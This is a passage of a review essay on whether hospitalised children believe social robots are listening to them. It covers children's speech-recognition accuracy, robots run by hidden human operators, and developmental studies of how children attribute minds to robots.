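# Do young patients think a social robot is listening? Anthropomorphism, belief and deception in paediatric care

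## What it means for a robot to listen, and for a child to believe it

Social robots are physically present machines built to interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture or touch. Hospitals, rehabilitation centres and autism clinics use them to distract children during procedures, lead exercises, explain what is about to happen, or keep children company. *Care provided by humanoid robots* (Ruiz, Malaquias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies of humanoid robots in care, eight of them with children. In one of these, at a hospital in Edmonton, Canada, a robot distracted children while staff put in an intravenous line. In another, in Tehran, a robot acted as a therapist's assistant for 7- to 12-year-olds with cancer. The children could tell it about their fears, which makes most sense if the robot or a person is listening.

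In June 2025, six-year-old Luca was walking with his mother down a corridor of a children's hospital in Worcester, Massachusetts, days after doctors diagnosed him with leukaemia. They ran into Robin, a robot 1.2 metres tall with a cartoon face on a screen. "Luca, how are you?" it asked, in a voice designed to sound like a seven-year-old girl's. "It's been awhile." The two had met once before. In *Hospitals are leaning on an AI-powered therapy robot* (Golden, 2025), his mother said that his face lit up and that seeing Robin was special "because she remembered him."

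Neither Luca nor his mother could tell whether software or a person had kept his name. The robot's software may have stored it. A member of staff may have passed it on, since *How Robin, the robotic companion, keeps patients calm during hospital visits* (Wessling, 2026) reports that hospitals can give Robin information about patients. Or a remote operator may have recognised him, because Robin was then only about 30% autonomous and a team of operators controlled the rest.

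Most of the research uses smaller and more humanlike robots than Robin, especially NAO, a two-legged robot from the French company Aldebaran. NAO is 58 cm tall and weighs 5.5 kg, and therapists use it in physical rehabilitation and autism therapy, as *Antisocial Today and Also Always* notes. MEDi is a NAO programmed for hospital use. Pepper, also from Aldebaran, is 120 cm tall and carries a tablet. Huggable is a plush teddy bear with touch sensors, designed for children's wards.

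### Four senses of listening

An adult who says "she's listening to me" usually means several things at once. Some of them can be true of a robot without the others, and a child may believe only some of them.

| Sense of listening | What it requires | What would suggest that a child believes it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting sound | A microphone picks up the voice | The child speaks up or moves closer after getting no response, or whispers so that the robot won't hear |
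| Attending to the speaker | The listener singles out this child from the other sounds in the room | The child waits for the robot to face them before starting, and stops when it turns away |
| Understanding the words | The content of the speech, and not just its presence, shapes what happens next | The child rephrases after a wrong answer, or expects the robot to use the information later |
| Caring about what is said | The child's news matters to the listener | The child expects bad news to upset the robot, and minds if it doesn't |

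None of this behaviour is conclusive. Children talk to dolls, and adults swear at satnavs, without any theory about what is inside. A child who says "yes, it can hear me" may mean only that the microphone works, which is usually true. Situations where belief and pretence would lead to different actions give better evidence. Suppose a child feels sick and needs a nurse. Telling the robot and then waiting would be fairly strong evidence that the child believes the robot understands. If the child gets up and finds an adult instead, the earlier conversation may have been a game.

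Researchers describe such beliefs with a few overlapping terms. Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human form, traits, behaviour or mental states to something that is not human. Perceived anthropomorphism is how humanlike a particular person thinks a robot is, rather than how humanlike its designers made it, and it can differ widely between two children looking at the same NAO robot. Mental state attribution is narrower. It means saying or showing that one believes a robot perceives, thinks, wants, feels or knows, and it includes attributing attention, understanding and care. Detecting sound is harder to classify, because a child who says "it hears me" may mean that the robot has a perception or only that its electronics work. A questionnaire that asks only "can the robot hear you?" does not separate these two meanings.

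### From the microphone to the reply

*Child Speech Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction* (Janssens, Verhelst and colleagues, 2024) describes spoken conversation with a machine as a brittle chain of separate technologies. Any one of them can fail while the robot's face still looks attentive.

A robot's listening starts with its microphones, and NAO's are not where a child would guess. *Body Knowledge and Emotion Recognition in Preschool Children* reports that the sixth version of NAO has loudspeakers in its ears, four microphones on the top and back of its head, and two cameras, one in the forehead and one in the mouth. A child who whispers in NAO's ear is therefore whispering into a loudspeaker. Janssens and colleagues compared NAO's own microphones with a portable recorder and a studio microphone, and NAO's gave the worst transcripts because they are so close to the motors and ventilation.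 The portable recorder did as well as the studio microphone, so the obvious remedy is to put a separate microphone on the table, although the child would then be talking to the robot while another device picks up the sound.

Software next has to decide when somebody is speaking and when they have finished. Janssens and colleagues used recordings of 11 children with an average age of 4.9 years. When a child said a single number, which took about a second, the clip was often too short for the software to register any speech, and the better systems got only about half of the numbers right. When a child paused during a long story, the transcription sometimes stopped there. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) warns that Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser from OpenAI, tends to produce words when nobody is speaking. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in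 *CHILDES-Aligned*, found that "yeah" and "mhm" were the hardest utterances to locate in a recording. This is a problem for clinics, where a frightened child may say little more than "yeah".

Speech recognition proper turns the sound into text. The standard measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and invented words divided by the number of words the child said. Because invented words count, the rate can exceed 100%. Two benchmarks, *KIRA* (2026) and *ChildVox* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), include recordings of elementary school pupils talking to a virtual science tutor. *ChildVox* also includes recordings of children in autism assessments. *Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR* (Ying, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) breaks the errors down by age. *Talking to Robots* (Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues, 2025)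 uses recordings chosen with robots in mind, including speech therapy sessions with children who have a cleft lip and palate.

| Who was speaking | Recogniser | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school pupils | Seven general models, as supplied | 13.9–38.1% | KIRA |
| Elementary school pupils | Best model after further training on such speech | 8.8% | KIRA |
| Ages 4–7, mostly scripted speech | Whisper (medium), as supplied | 39.1% | Ying and colleagues |
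| Ages 4–7, mostly scripted speech | Best model trained on children's speech | 7.8% | Ying and colleagues |
| Children in autism assessments | Best of five models | 40.2% | Feng and colleagues |
| Children with cleft lip and palate | Best of four models, as supplied | 169.7% | Pekarek Rosin and colleagues |

Training on children's voices clearly helps a great deal, and a robot with a well-tuned recogniser should now recognise most of what a healthy nine-year-old says in a quiet room. Recognition is worse for many patients. The cleft palate figure is extreme partly because many of the recordings are single words or syllables, for which the models produced strings of invented text, sometimes after misidentifying the language as Arabic or Korean. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) reports more errors for children with more severe autism-related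 behaviours, in both younger and older groups. *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026) reports that up to 78% of children with cerebral palsy have dysarthria (slurred or slow speech), which can cut recognition accuracy to 50–60%. Pekarek Rosin and colleagues found that models which coped with one problem did much worse when background noise and a speech impairment occurred together, as they easily can on a rehabilitation ward.

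An imperfect transcript can still be useful. In tests by Janssens and colleagues, Whisper got only 36.8% of the young children's sentences exactly right, but 60.3% were right apart from small grammatical slips, compared with 20.3% for the best system in 2017. Recognition became nearly perfect when the software only had to identify which of five known sentences the child had said. A robot therefore recognises speech most accurately when the child has few options for what to say.

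The system then has to choose a reply to the text, and there are roughly three ways to do this. A script fixes the robot's lines in advance. *Yeah, I Can Play That* (2026), a study with Pepper in a daycare centre in Lübeck, considered a language model but settled on a fixed sequence. It also added "yes" and "no" buttons to Pepper's tablet because the robot's recognition of children was unreliable. A database pairs expected questions with stored answers, and the program looks for the closest match; it fails when a child asks about something its developers did not foresee. A language model composes a new reply. *A GPT-reinforced social robot for patient communication* describes such a system for a Dutch rheumatology department, built on Furhat, a robot with an animated face. One cloud service transcribes what the patient says, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 looks for an answer in web pages that physicians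 have checked, and another service turns the answer into speech. When this kind of system fails, it typically gives a fluent answer to something the patient did not say.

Delay is a further problem. People answer each other after about 200 milliseconds on average, and designers of spoken systems treat 700 to 1,000 milliseconds as acceptable. Janssens and colleagues got transcripts in under a second from a computer with a graphics card, but Whisper's large model took 30.5 seconds on an ordinary processor. A child who waits that long will probably decide that the robot didn't hear, even if the transcript is flawless.

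The robot's voice and movement come last in the chain. They are the only part the child can observe, and they do not depend on the rest. A programmer can make a robot turn its head and nod every few seconds even with the microphone unplugged.

### When a person is at the controls

In teleoperation, which researchers also call the Wizard of Oz technique, a person controls the robot's speech or movement, often without the child knowing. Huggable, a robotic bear, is one example. *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction* (Howcroft, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2026) explains that an operator watches and listens to the child and speaks through the bear in real time, while software shifts the pitch of the operator's voice. The bear's touch sensors also send signals to the operator, so the operator can tell when the child squeezes its paw.

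Robin began in a similar way at UCLA's children's hospital. UCLA Health's *Welcome, Robin the AI robot* describes a plan for a child life specialist, a professional who helps children cope with illness through play and preparation, to supply the robot's voice and control its expressions remotely for a year. By August 2026, the co-founder of Robin's maker was telling Wessling that AI could handle "most situations", with operators handling the rest behind the scenes. That is hard to reconcile with the 30% figure from a year earlier unless the software improved quickly or the company counts differently.

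An operator can also control a robot only in part. Biagi, Iani and Biagiotti (2025), in *The use of the social robot NAO in medical settings*, built two ways of running NAO during heart examinations of autistic children, and showed videos of both to 23 doctors. In "Puppet mode" the doctor watches through the camera in NAO's head and types sentences for it to speak, as operators do for some of MEDi's replies. "Assistant mode" uses NAO's microphones, Whisper and ChatGPT, and looks far more like a robot that listens, but it is designed to process the doctor's speech. The doctor asks NAO to do something, and the language model turns the request into actions and lines. A child who sees NAO respond promptly to speech could reasonably conclude that it is following the child's words too.

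When a child talks to Huggable, a human operator hears the child's voice, attends to it and understands the words. The operator quite possibly cares, too, since caring about sick children is often their job. The usual sceptical remark that nobody is listening is therefore false for Huggable. Leaving aside whether staff should tell the child about the operator, the child is right that someone is listening but mistakes the robot for that person. When a robot runs a fixed script with no operator, nobody is listening through it, though a parent or nurse in the room may well be listening. A researcher therefore can't mark "it understands me" as a mistake without first finding out what was producing the replies that day.

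In *Child–Robot Relationship Formation*, van Straten, Peter and Kühne (2019) reviewed 86 publications and pointed out that many studies rely on a hidden operator. This lets the robot respond well to whatever a child does, but most families would meet a robot under different conditions, which affects how far the research carries over. Beliefs that children form about a robot with an adult's comprehension may not last after a week with one that often misses a simple "yes".

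### What language models have changed

Until a few years ago, if a child said something unexpected and the robot gave a relevant reply, a person was very likely controlling it, because scripts and databases quickly failed outside their topic. By 2026, software could routinely give such replies. In *ELLA*, Antony, Cao and colleagues (2026) put a storytelling robot in the homes of ten children aged 4 to 6 for eight days. It ran without an operator, and a language model generated stories around each child's interests.

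A robot can give a fitting reply without having recognised the child's words correctly. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Robot-Assisted Learning of Morphological Structures* (2025) describes a guessing game with preschoolers who have language difficulties, in which a Furhat robot gave a clue about an animal that lives in foreign countries. A child answered, but the speech recogniser misrecognised the pronunciation and passed on the word "dig". "Almost correct!" the robot replied with an excited expression, and then turned its head towards the next player. The reply worked for the children as a turn in the game, although the language model had never received the child's word and had only inferred from the context what sort of answer belonged there.

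A single relevant reply could come from a human operator, a language model with a correct or incorrect transcript, or a script that says "tell me more" at the right moment. It no longer shows whether the robot processed the meaning of the child's sentence or just waited for it to end. Longer exchanges are more informative. If the reply changes when the child changes one word, or refers to a detail from ten minutes earlier that no script could have anticipated, then something is processing the content, though it could be either software or a person.

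Whether the software understands what a child says is an open question. On one view, understanding a sentence means being able to use it properly, by drawing the right inferences, answering questions about it and noticing when it conflicts with something said earlier. Language models do a good deal of this. On another view, understanding "the needle hurt" requires some acquaintance with needles or pain, which skill with text cannot provide. More accurate speech recognition won't settle which view is correct. A six-year-old who says "it understood me" about a robot running a fixed script is mistaken. If the robot runs on a language model and transcribed the child's words correctly, whether the child is mistaken depends on which view is correct.

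## Interviews and questionnaires: what children say robots can hear, think and feel

The simplest way to find out what a child believes about a robot is to ask. Researchers show children a robot, or a picture of one, ask questions such as "Can it think?" or "Does it have feelings?", and count the answers. Many children say yes, but their reasons matter, because a confused four-year-old, a child who is playing along and a child with a considered view about machines can all give that answer.

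### Why a child might say that a robot thinks

The oldest explanation is animism. The psychologist Jean Piaget argued in 1929 that children under about six treat objects as conscious, and that this fades at around nine. In 1985 the psychologist Susan Carey proposed instead that young children do this because they know too little biology to understand what being alive involves, and that they understand it better by ten. *Weaving a Theory of Artificial Minds* (Bharadwaj and Dubé, 2024) compares the two accounts in a review of 70 articles on how children understand computers and AI. Both accounts treat the belief as an error that children outgrow.

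Severson and Carlson (2010), in *Behaving as or behaving as if?*, discuss the possibility that children are forming a new category for things that are neither alive nor not alive. A ten-year-old could then say that a robot is a machine and thinks, and see no contradiction. Severson and Carlson also consider whether children are pretending. About two-thirds of children aged 3 to 7 play with invisible companions, act out characters or give toys personalities, and a child who says that a teddy is hungry usually knows that this is pretend.

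The three-factor account, which Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published in 2007, covers adults as well as children. *Anthropomorphizing Technology* (Festerling and Siraj, 2021) explains the first factor as people's knowledge of themselves and other people, which they know best and so use to guess at the inner workings of an unfamiliar thing. The other two factors are motives, the desire for company and the desire to understand and control one's surroundings. On this account, someone who is lonely or baffled by a machine should be quicker to credit it with a mind.

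| Explanation | What should happen with age | What children should say |
|---|---|---|
| Animism | Common before six, mostly gone by nine or ten | The robot is alive, and it thinks and feels |
| New category | Answers change but do not disappear | It isn't alive, or is in between, yet it thinks and feels |
| Pretence | Falls as imaginary play declines | Whatever suits the game, until an adult asks what is really true |
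| Three-factor account | Present at every age | More about humanlike or puzzling robots, and more from lonely children |

The three-factor account and the new category can both be true, because the first describes how a person arrives at a belief about a robot and the second describes a belief they might arrive at. Animism and pretence are harder to combine, at least in the same child at the same moment, because an animistic child sincerely believes what they say about the robot.

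### What happens as children get older

In *Do children perceive robots as alive?*, Tanya Beran and Ramirez-Serrano (2010) interviewed 198 children in Canada, aged 5 to 16, who had watched a robot arm stack blocks. A fuller account by Beran, Ramirez-Serrano and colleagues (2011), *Understanding how children understand robots*, sorted the answers into thinking, feeling and behaving. They concluded that a significant proportion of children attributed all three to the robot, especially feelings, which suggests that a robot does not need a face for children to see it this way. The overall result is a poor test of Piaget's theory, though, because the sample mixes children young enough to be animists with children who should have outgrown animism years earlier.

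Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) ran a better test in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*. They recruited 90 children in Seattle, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a Japanese humanoid robot on wheels, while a hidden operator controlled it. Robovie shook hands, talked about coral, complimented the child's shoes but wrongly called them orange, and asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave. During a guessing game, a second experimenter came in and told Robovie that it had to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair and said, "I'm scared of being in the closet." The experimenter put it there anyway. Each child then had a 50-minute interview.

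| Percentage who gave this answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie is intelligent | 93 | 73 | 70 |
| It was interested in the aquarium | 90 | 73 | 63 |
| It can be sad | 70 | 73 | 46 |
| It has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 |
| I could trust it with a secret | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| It can be my friend | 83 | 87 | 60 |

About two-thirds of the nine-year-olds said that Robovie had feelings, as did slightly more of the twelve-year-olds. If Piaget was right about the timing, few children in any of the age groups should have said so. Fewer 15-year-olds did. On a score that adds up the first four questions, the two younger groups averaged 3.0 and the oldest 2.2. Embarrassment may explain some of that drop, because a 15-year-old has more to lose by telling an adult that a machine can be sad.

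When the interviewer asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no, and 38% would not choose. One child said, "He's like, he's half living, half not." The children's moral judgments also placed Robovie between an object and a person. All of them thought it was fine to put a broom in a closet, 54% thought it was wrong to put Robovie in one, and 98% thought it was wrong to put a person in one. Yet only 14% said that nobody could own Robovie. These answers roughly fit Severson and Carlson's new category and are hard to explain by animism.

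Children disagreed a good deal, which the averages do not show. When Kahn and colleagues grouped the children by their overall pattern of answers, 32% granted Robovie high standing on every count, and another 28% granted it moderate to low standing throughout. These groups did not differ clearly by age, so knowing only a child's age gives a nurse little idea of what that child will make of a robot.

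The study's numbers are probably higher because, shortly before an adult asked whether Robovie had feelings, the child had heard Robovie protest that its feelings were hurt. A child who answered yes may have simply believed what the robot said. The results are still interesting because many hospital robots also claim to have feelings, but a robot that made no such claims might get lower figures.

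Younger children seem more likely to say that robots can hear, think and feel. In *A Robot Is Not Worth Another*, Manzi, Peretti and colleagues (2020) tested Italian children aged 5, 7 and 9 and analysed the answers of 144 of them. Each child looked at a picture of a person and a picture of either NAO or Robovie, a more mechanical-looking robot with no legs or hands and a microphone that looks like a mouth. The children answered 25 yes-or-no questions about each picture, in five groups of five. On average, they answered yes to 2.7 of the 5 questions in each group for the robots and 4.6 for the person. Five-year-olds gave the robots about 0.4 more yeses per group than seven-year-olds did and about 0.6 more than nine-year-olds did.

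Manzi and colleagues explain this by animism, and they may be right. But the same five-year-olds also rated the *person* about 0.6 lower than the older children did, so they distinguished less between people and machines both by rating machines higher and by rating people lower. Animism doesn't obviously explain the lower ratings for people. Some five-year-olds may simply have found the questions hard.

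The older children also distinguished more between the robots. Seven- and nine-year-olds attributed more to NAO than to Robovie in nearly every group of questions, whereas five-year-olds rated the two differently only on perceiving and knowing. The usual age trend reversed for emotions. Five-year-olds attributed fewer emotions to NAO than older children did, because they tended to deny that it could be angry, sad or afraid. They seem to have thought of it as an always cheerful playmate. This matters for the fourth sense of listening, because a child who believes that NAO can't be sad presumably doesn't expect bad news to upset it, however well they think it hears.

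Cameron, Fernando and colleagues (2017), in *Children's age influences their use of biological and mechanical questions*, had children ask a robot questions instead of answering questions about it. In earlier work, including an experiment in which some children saw a person operating the robot, Cameron's group had asked children to place a robot on a scale from machine to person. Children tended to put it somewhere in the middle. They may have believed it was a hybrid, or they may have chosen the middle only because the scale had one. So the group invited 91 children in two English primary schools to put their own questions to Zeno, a humanoid robot about 60 cm tall with an expressive face. The children asked 398 questions, 263 of them different, and two researchers sorted these without knowing what the study was meant to test.

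Children aged 5 to 7 asked more often about biology and age, with questions such as "What do you eat?" and "When is your birthday?" Those aged 9 and 10 asked more about what Zeno could do, whether it was a robot, whether it was a boy, and what it felt. A few questions mixed biology and machinery, including "Do you go to the doctors to get your wires checked?" The form of a question can be as informative as its topic, because a child who asks what a robot eats has already assumed that it eats, whereas asking "Do you feel?" suggests the child has noticed that it might not.

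Nobody suggested the topic to the children, which strengthens this evidence, but the age comparison is weaker because the two groups asked their questions under different conditions. The younger children had played Simon Says with Zeno alone and asked their questions aloud into a headset microphone. The older ones had done exercises in front of classmates and wrote their questions down first, knowing that they might have to read them out. Writing for an audience could make questions more sensible at any age. Zeno's answers may also have steered the conversation, since a researcher covertly picked them from a prepared list, using "What a great question!" for anything unexpected.

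Together, the studies suggest that children become less likely to say that a robot eats, grows or is alive from an early age, as Piaget and Carey would predict, but continue to say for much longer that it thinks or feels.

### Not alive, but able to hear

The result closest to listening comes from a Japanese study, *Preschoolers' and Adults' Animism Tendencies Toward a Humanoid Robot* (2021), in which Okanda, Taniguchi and colleagues questioned three-year-olds, five-year-olds and adults before and after they interacted with a humanoid robot. They asked separately about biological, psychological and perceptual properties, and about the properties of manufactured objects. This let them distinguish animism errors, in which a person attributes biological properties to a robot along with the others, from what they call agentic animism, in which a person attributes perceptual and psychological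 properties to it but not biological ones. Piaget's term covers both.

Three-year-olds mistakenly attributed biological properties to the robot, though less after meeting it than before. Five-year-olds did not do this at either point, but after interacting with the robot they attributed more perceptual properties to it, which include seeing and hearing. Adults also attributed more perceptual properties to the robot afterwards, but the increase was modest.

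After contact with the robot, the three-year-olds were less sure that it was alive, while the five-year-olds credited it with more perception. The children more likely learned from what the robot did than simply came to see it as more like a person or as a machine, since either of those changes should have shifted both beliefs in the same direction. A robot's response to speech is good evidence that it detects sound, but no evidence that it eats. If so, the five-year-olds who changed their minds were being sensible, and they were probably correct in the first sense of listening. A score for perceptual properties doesn't show whether they also came to think that the robot understood them or cared.

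Children can also say that a robot listens when it has shown no sign of doing so. Gena and Capecchi (2023), in *Mental state attribution to educational robots*, gave a questionnaire to a primary school class in Turin that had spent two hours programming mBot, a small robot for teaching coding. The children made it move, light up a panel and avoid obstacles with an ultrasonic distance sensor. Nothing in the lesson involved talking to it, but 11 of the 14 who answered the question said that it could listen "a lot", and 12 of 21 said that it could understand "a lot". They may have inferred this from the word "sensors", which came up often in the lesson, or they may have used "listen" to mean obeying a program, as parents do when they complain that a child doesn't listen.

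A second class had done a coding lesson without the robot and saw only pictures of it. About 70% of their answers were "no", compared with 34% in the class that had handled the robot. The classes were small and children were not randomly assigned to them, so the size of the gap means little. But the gap suggests that studies using pictures, including the comparison of NAO with Robovie, may well underestimate the abilities children would attribute to a robot in the room.

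Fewer studies have examined attending, the second sense of listening. In *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze*, Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) tested 58 children aged 3 to 5. The children took a person's gaze as a sign of what the person liked, but did not interpret a robot's gaze this way. This is a problem for a simple animist account, which predicts that preschoolers will treat a robot's eyes like anyone else's. It also suggests that young children may not think a robot facing them is interested in them, although liking a thing is not quite the same as attending to a speaker.

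Severson and Carlson listed five kinds of evidence needed to establish a new category. First, children should attribute traits of both living and nonliving things to robots, and they do. Second, these views should persist as children grow up, and the answers of 15-year-olds in Seattle and adults in Japan suggest that they partly do. Third, children should see robots as doing what people do by different means. Severson and Carlson cite a 1995 study in which five-year-olds said that robots have no brains, while children of 7 and 11 said that a robot has a brain, though not one like a person's. Fourth, the belief should become more common in generations that grow up with more capable robots. None of the studies here can show that, because each compared children of different ages at roughly one time. Fifth, children should mean what they say about robots.

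### Whether they are pretending

Severson and Carlson give reasons to doubt that children are only pretending. In ordinary pretend play, the child decides that the teddy is hungry, or a doctor. A robot comes with a name, a voice and a personality that somebody else chose, which leaves the child less to invent. Children do play with ready-made characters such as Batman, but mostly by *being* Batman. They also know from about the age of 4 that such characters are not real, except for figures like Santa Claus, whom adults actively vouch for. The Santa Claus case is uncomfortable for hospitals, because staff who say "Robin was so excited to see you" are vouching for a robot in much the same way.

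Comparing ages is also a rough way to check whether children were pretending when they talked about Robovie's feelings. About a third of nine-year-olds have an imaginary companion, but only 9% of twelve-year-olds do. If talk about Robovie's feelings were the same kind of pretence, it should have become much less common between 9 and 12, but it did not decline at all. This doesn't rule out pretence, because twelve-year-olds might still play along with an adult's game without having imaginary friends of their own.

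Children may also be polite to a robot out of social habit, so their politeness is not clear evidence of belief. When Robovie got the colour of the shoes wrong, 58% of the children let it pass. Asked why, 37% said they had wanted to be polite or had felt awkward, and one did not want to embarrass a robot they had just met. In experiments that Severson and Carlson describe, adults gave a computer kinder feedback when the computer itself asked for it, even though they said that it is inappropriate to credit computers with human traits.

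What young children say can also differ from what they do. Taniguchi and Okanda (2024) studied both how three- and five-year-olds handled a humanoid robot and other objects and what they said about them. Three-year-olds tended to say that hitting the objects was acceptable, but they didn't treat them roughly themselves. A researcher relying only on the interviews would have expected rougher handling.

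Children may be pretending when they attribute mental states to a robot, and the obvious remedy is to give them a reason to be truthful. Garmon, Sweezy and Severson (2026) did this in *People, Robots, and Dolls*, using a person, a robot and a doll. They also tested whether the children understood that somebody can believe something false. Among children motivated to share their true beliefs, those with a better understanding of false belief attributed more mental states. If these attributions were only pretence that less advanced children had failed to recognise, the more advanced children should have been the first to drop them. The result is ambiguous, however, because children who understand minds well are also keener to pretend, as Severson and Carlson point out. They had proposed that a link between understanding minds and attributing mental states would be a sign of pretence.

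### Loneliness, puzzlement and looks

The seven- and nine-year-olds attributed more to the robot that looked more human, which gives the three-factor account some support. Experience with machines also seems to matter. In a 2008 study that Severson and Carlson cite, children who had more exposure to robots were less likely to call one alive and more likely to call it intelligent, in a way unlike either humans or animals.

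These studies barely test the two motives. Festerling and Siraj cite research, largely on adults, in which the need for company or control affects how humanlike a machine seems. The interviews with children mostly recorded age and sex, but not whether the child was lonely or anxious. Kahn and colleagues found that 84% of the children thought they might like to spend time with Robovie if they were lonely, but this shows what children think robots are good for, not whether loneliness makes a robot seem more humanlike.

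This gap makes the results hard to apply in a hospital. The children in Seattle, Italy and England came from a university's volunteer pool and from ordinary schools. A child in an isolation room after a transplant has less company and less control than almost any of them. If Epley and colleagues are right, that child should attribute more of a mind to a robot than a healthy child of the same age would, and the figures above would be too low for such patients.

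### How the questions shape the answers

Manzi and colleagues used the Attribution of Mental States questionnaire (AMS), a common choice with children. Its 25 questions cover perception, emotions, wishes and intentions, imagination, and knowledge. Each yes scores one point, so the total runs from 0 to 25. Gena and Capecchi replaced the yes/no answers with three faces for "a lot", "a little" and "no".

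Young children tend to say yes to yes-or-no questions, particularly when they are unsure, and this inflates their scores. The usual safeguard is to ask the same questions about something else. The AMS asks about a person, which does not help much because the right answer is nearly always yes. A child who says yes to everything gets full marks for the person and also appears to believe that the robot has a complete mental life. Asking about a table or a lamp would reveal the habit. In the Italian data, the five-year-olds' lower scores for the person show that they were not all saying yes to everything, but this evidence came more from luck than from the scale's design.

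Children also try to give adults the answers they seem to want. In Seattle, the interviewer had just chatted with Robovie, argued with it about coral and conceded that it was right, which would suggest to most children that they should take the robot seriously. Kahn and colleagues worded their question about the hidden operator more carefully. They said that another child thought a person at a nearby computer was controlling Robovie, and asked whether that child was right. Agreeing would have been easier, so the 81% who disagreed were clearly not just being agreeable, although they were wrong about the operator.

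A sorting task avoids some of this because the child doesn't have to say anything. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019), in *Assessing Children's Perceptions and Acceptance of a Social Robot*, gave 86 Boston children aged 3 to 8 a line with a picture of a woman at position 1 and a table at position 10. The children had just spent 20 minutes with Tega, a robot that a hidden person operated. On average they placed Tega at 4.8, slightly nearer the woman than the table and almost level with a cat (4.7). They placed a baby at 2.5, a teddy bear at 6.0 and a computer at 7.6. But a second group of Boston children, aged 4 to 7 and from four schools, placed Tega nearer the table, at 6.2 at the start of an eight-session study and 6.0 at the end. The line has the same weakness as Cameron's scale, because every object has to go somewhere on it. It also doesn't show why a child put Tega beside the cat.

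Another approach is to test whether children can work out what a robot would think. Goldman, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Children's attribution of mental states to humans and social robots*, gave four-year-olds the Theory of Mind Scale, a standard set of tasks about what a character wants, knows or believes, with either a person or a NAO robot as the character. They also interviewed the children about the character. The tasks require more reasoning than answering yes to a question, but passing them doesn't prove that a child believes the robot has a mind, because psychologists routinely run the same tasks with toy figures, and a child can reason about what a toy figure "thinks".

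The worst problem with asking about listening is that a child who says a robot can "hear" may mean that it detects sound or that it understands it. The AMS has separate questions about listening, which counts as perceiving, and understanding, which counts as knowing, but researchers usually add each answer to four others and report only the sum. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal asked children whether they would like to be good friends with a robot "who can't hear well". Most were willing, which shows something about their kindness but not what they thought hearing was.

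Asking children about the consequences of talking to the robot would help. A researcher could have the child say something to it and then ask four questions, one for each sense of listening: Does it know that somebody spoke? Does it know that it was you? Could it tell your mum what you said? Would it mind if the news was bad? A child who answers yes to the first two and no to the last two has given a clear and quite possibly accurate account of the machine. None of the studies above included such a series of questions.

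### Robots and toys that use language models

Nearly all of these answers are about robots that followed scripts, had hidden operators or appeared only in pictures. There is still little research on children and talking machines that run on language models. A June 2026 article in the digital health journal JMIR reports that a University of Cambridge team studying AI toys and early development found only seven studies, all published between 2019 and 2022, before such models became widespread. The team then observed 14 children and their parents.

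At the University of Washington, eight children came in twice to play with AI toys and then filled in comic strips about what might happen next. Jason Yip, one of the researchers, said that children have always used their imagination to make toys move and talk, and that "now the script has been flipped". Severson and Carlson make the same point about who controls the character, and it applies more strongly to a toy that makes up its own lines. The comics are a good way to learn about children's hopes and worries, but a drawing of a toy plotting at night should not be counted as a belief, because the child was asked to imagine something.

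In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) measured children's brain activity as well as what they attributed to the chatbot, and compared sessions with and without a parent present. Brain measurements avoid children's tendency to say yes to questions, but they can't distinguish "it hears me" from "it understands me" any better than a questionnaire can. A chatbot also has no body, so the results may not apply to a robot that turns its head.

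The Robovie study may be a better guide to present-day robots than its date suggests. Kahn and colleagues used a hidden operator because they wanted behaviour that no robot of the time could manage but a future one might. For a nine-year-old today, meeting a language-model robot is closer to what those children experienced than to meeting a 2012 robot working alone. Four out of five children in the study wrongly denied that a person was controlling Robovie, but a child who says the same about a language-model robot today may well be right.

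### Whether the children are mistaken

Festerling and Siraj object to how most of this research treats children's answers. Saying that a child anthropomorphises a machine assumes that the child has wrongly given it a human quality. But adults formed their idea of what is uniquely human when only humans could hold a conversation. A child who has talked to Alexa since before they could read may never have learned that talking and understanding are uniquely human. On the three-factor account, people make guesses about machines from what they know of humans, and these children gained that knowledge while growing up with talking machines. A child who says that a machine understands would then be using the word in a newer sense, and the researcher's label of anthropomorphism would be out of date.

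This view draws on the pragmatism of the philosopher William James, who saw a distinction such as human and nonhuman as a tool that people keep because it is useful. Festerling and Siraj can also cite findings that suggest children do not mistake voice assistants for people. In their earlier interviews, children rated voice assistants as faster and more accurate than people on facts, but rated people higher on common sense, creativity and following a conversation. In another study, children expected an assistant to make them laugh on command, but found the idea of it laughing by itself disturbing.

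The objection works well against a researcher who marks "it's clever" or "it's sort of alive" as an error. It works less well where a belief has consequences, which a pragmatist in particular should care about. For example, a child who feels sick might tell the robot and then wait for a nurse. If the robot has no means of calling one, a child who thinks it understood is wrong in every sense of "understood", old or new, and the mistake could do harm. The children who denied that anybody was controlling Robovie were also wrong, whatever they meant by "robot".

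The test is harder to apply to caring. A boy who says that the robot likes him may expect it to miss him when he goes home, which is probably false, or may expect only that it will be friendly again tomorrow, which is probably true. On every questionnaire described here, he would have given the same answer in either case.

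## Experiments that change how the robot responds

Interviews show what children believe about a robot after meeting it, but rarely which part of its behaviour persuaded them. To find that out, an experimenter has to change one thing the robot does and keep the rest the same. In *Telling Stories to Robots*, Park, Gelsomini and colleagues (2017) varied the small signs of attention that people give while listening. Their robot gave these signs at suitable moments without recognising any words, and children compared it with an otherwise identical robot that gave them at random.

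### Nodding without recognising a word

A backchannel is a listener's brief signal of attention, such as a nod, a glance or an "mm-hm". To learn how young children use such signals, Park and colleagues filmed 18 kindergarteners telling each other stories in pairs. Children who were listening looked at the storyteller, leaned forward and smiled. They nodded only 18 times in 58 stories, and most of the children never nodded, so a robot that nods steadily is copying adults rather than the child's friends.

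Park and colleagues then wrote four rules for when the robot should respond. The rules use only the sound of the child's voice.

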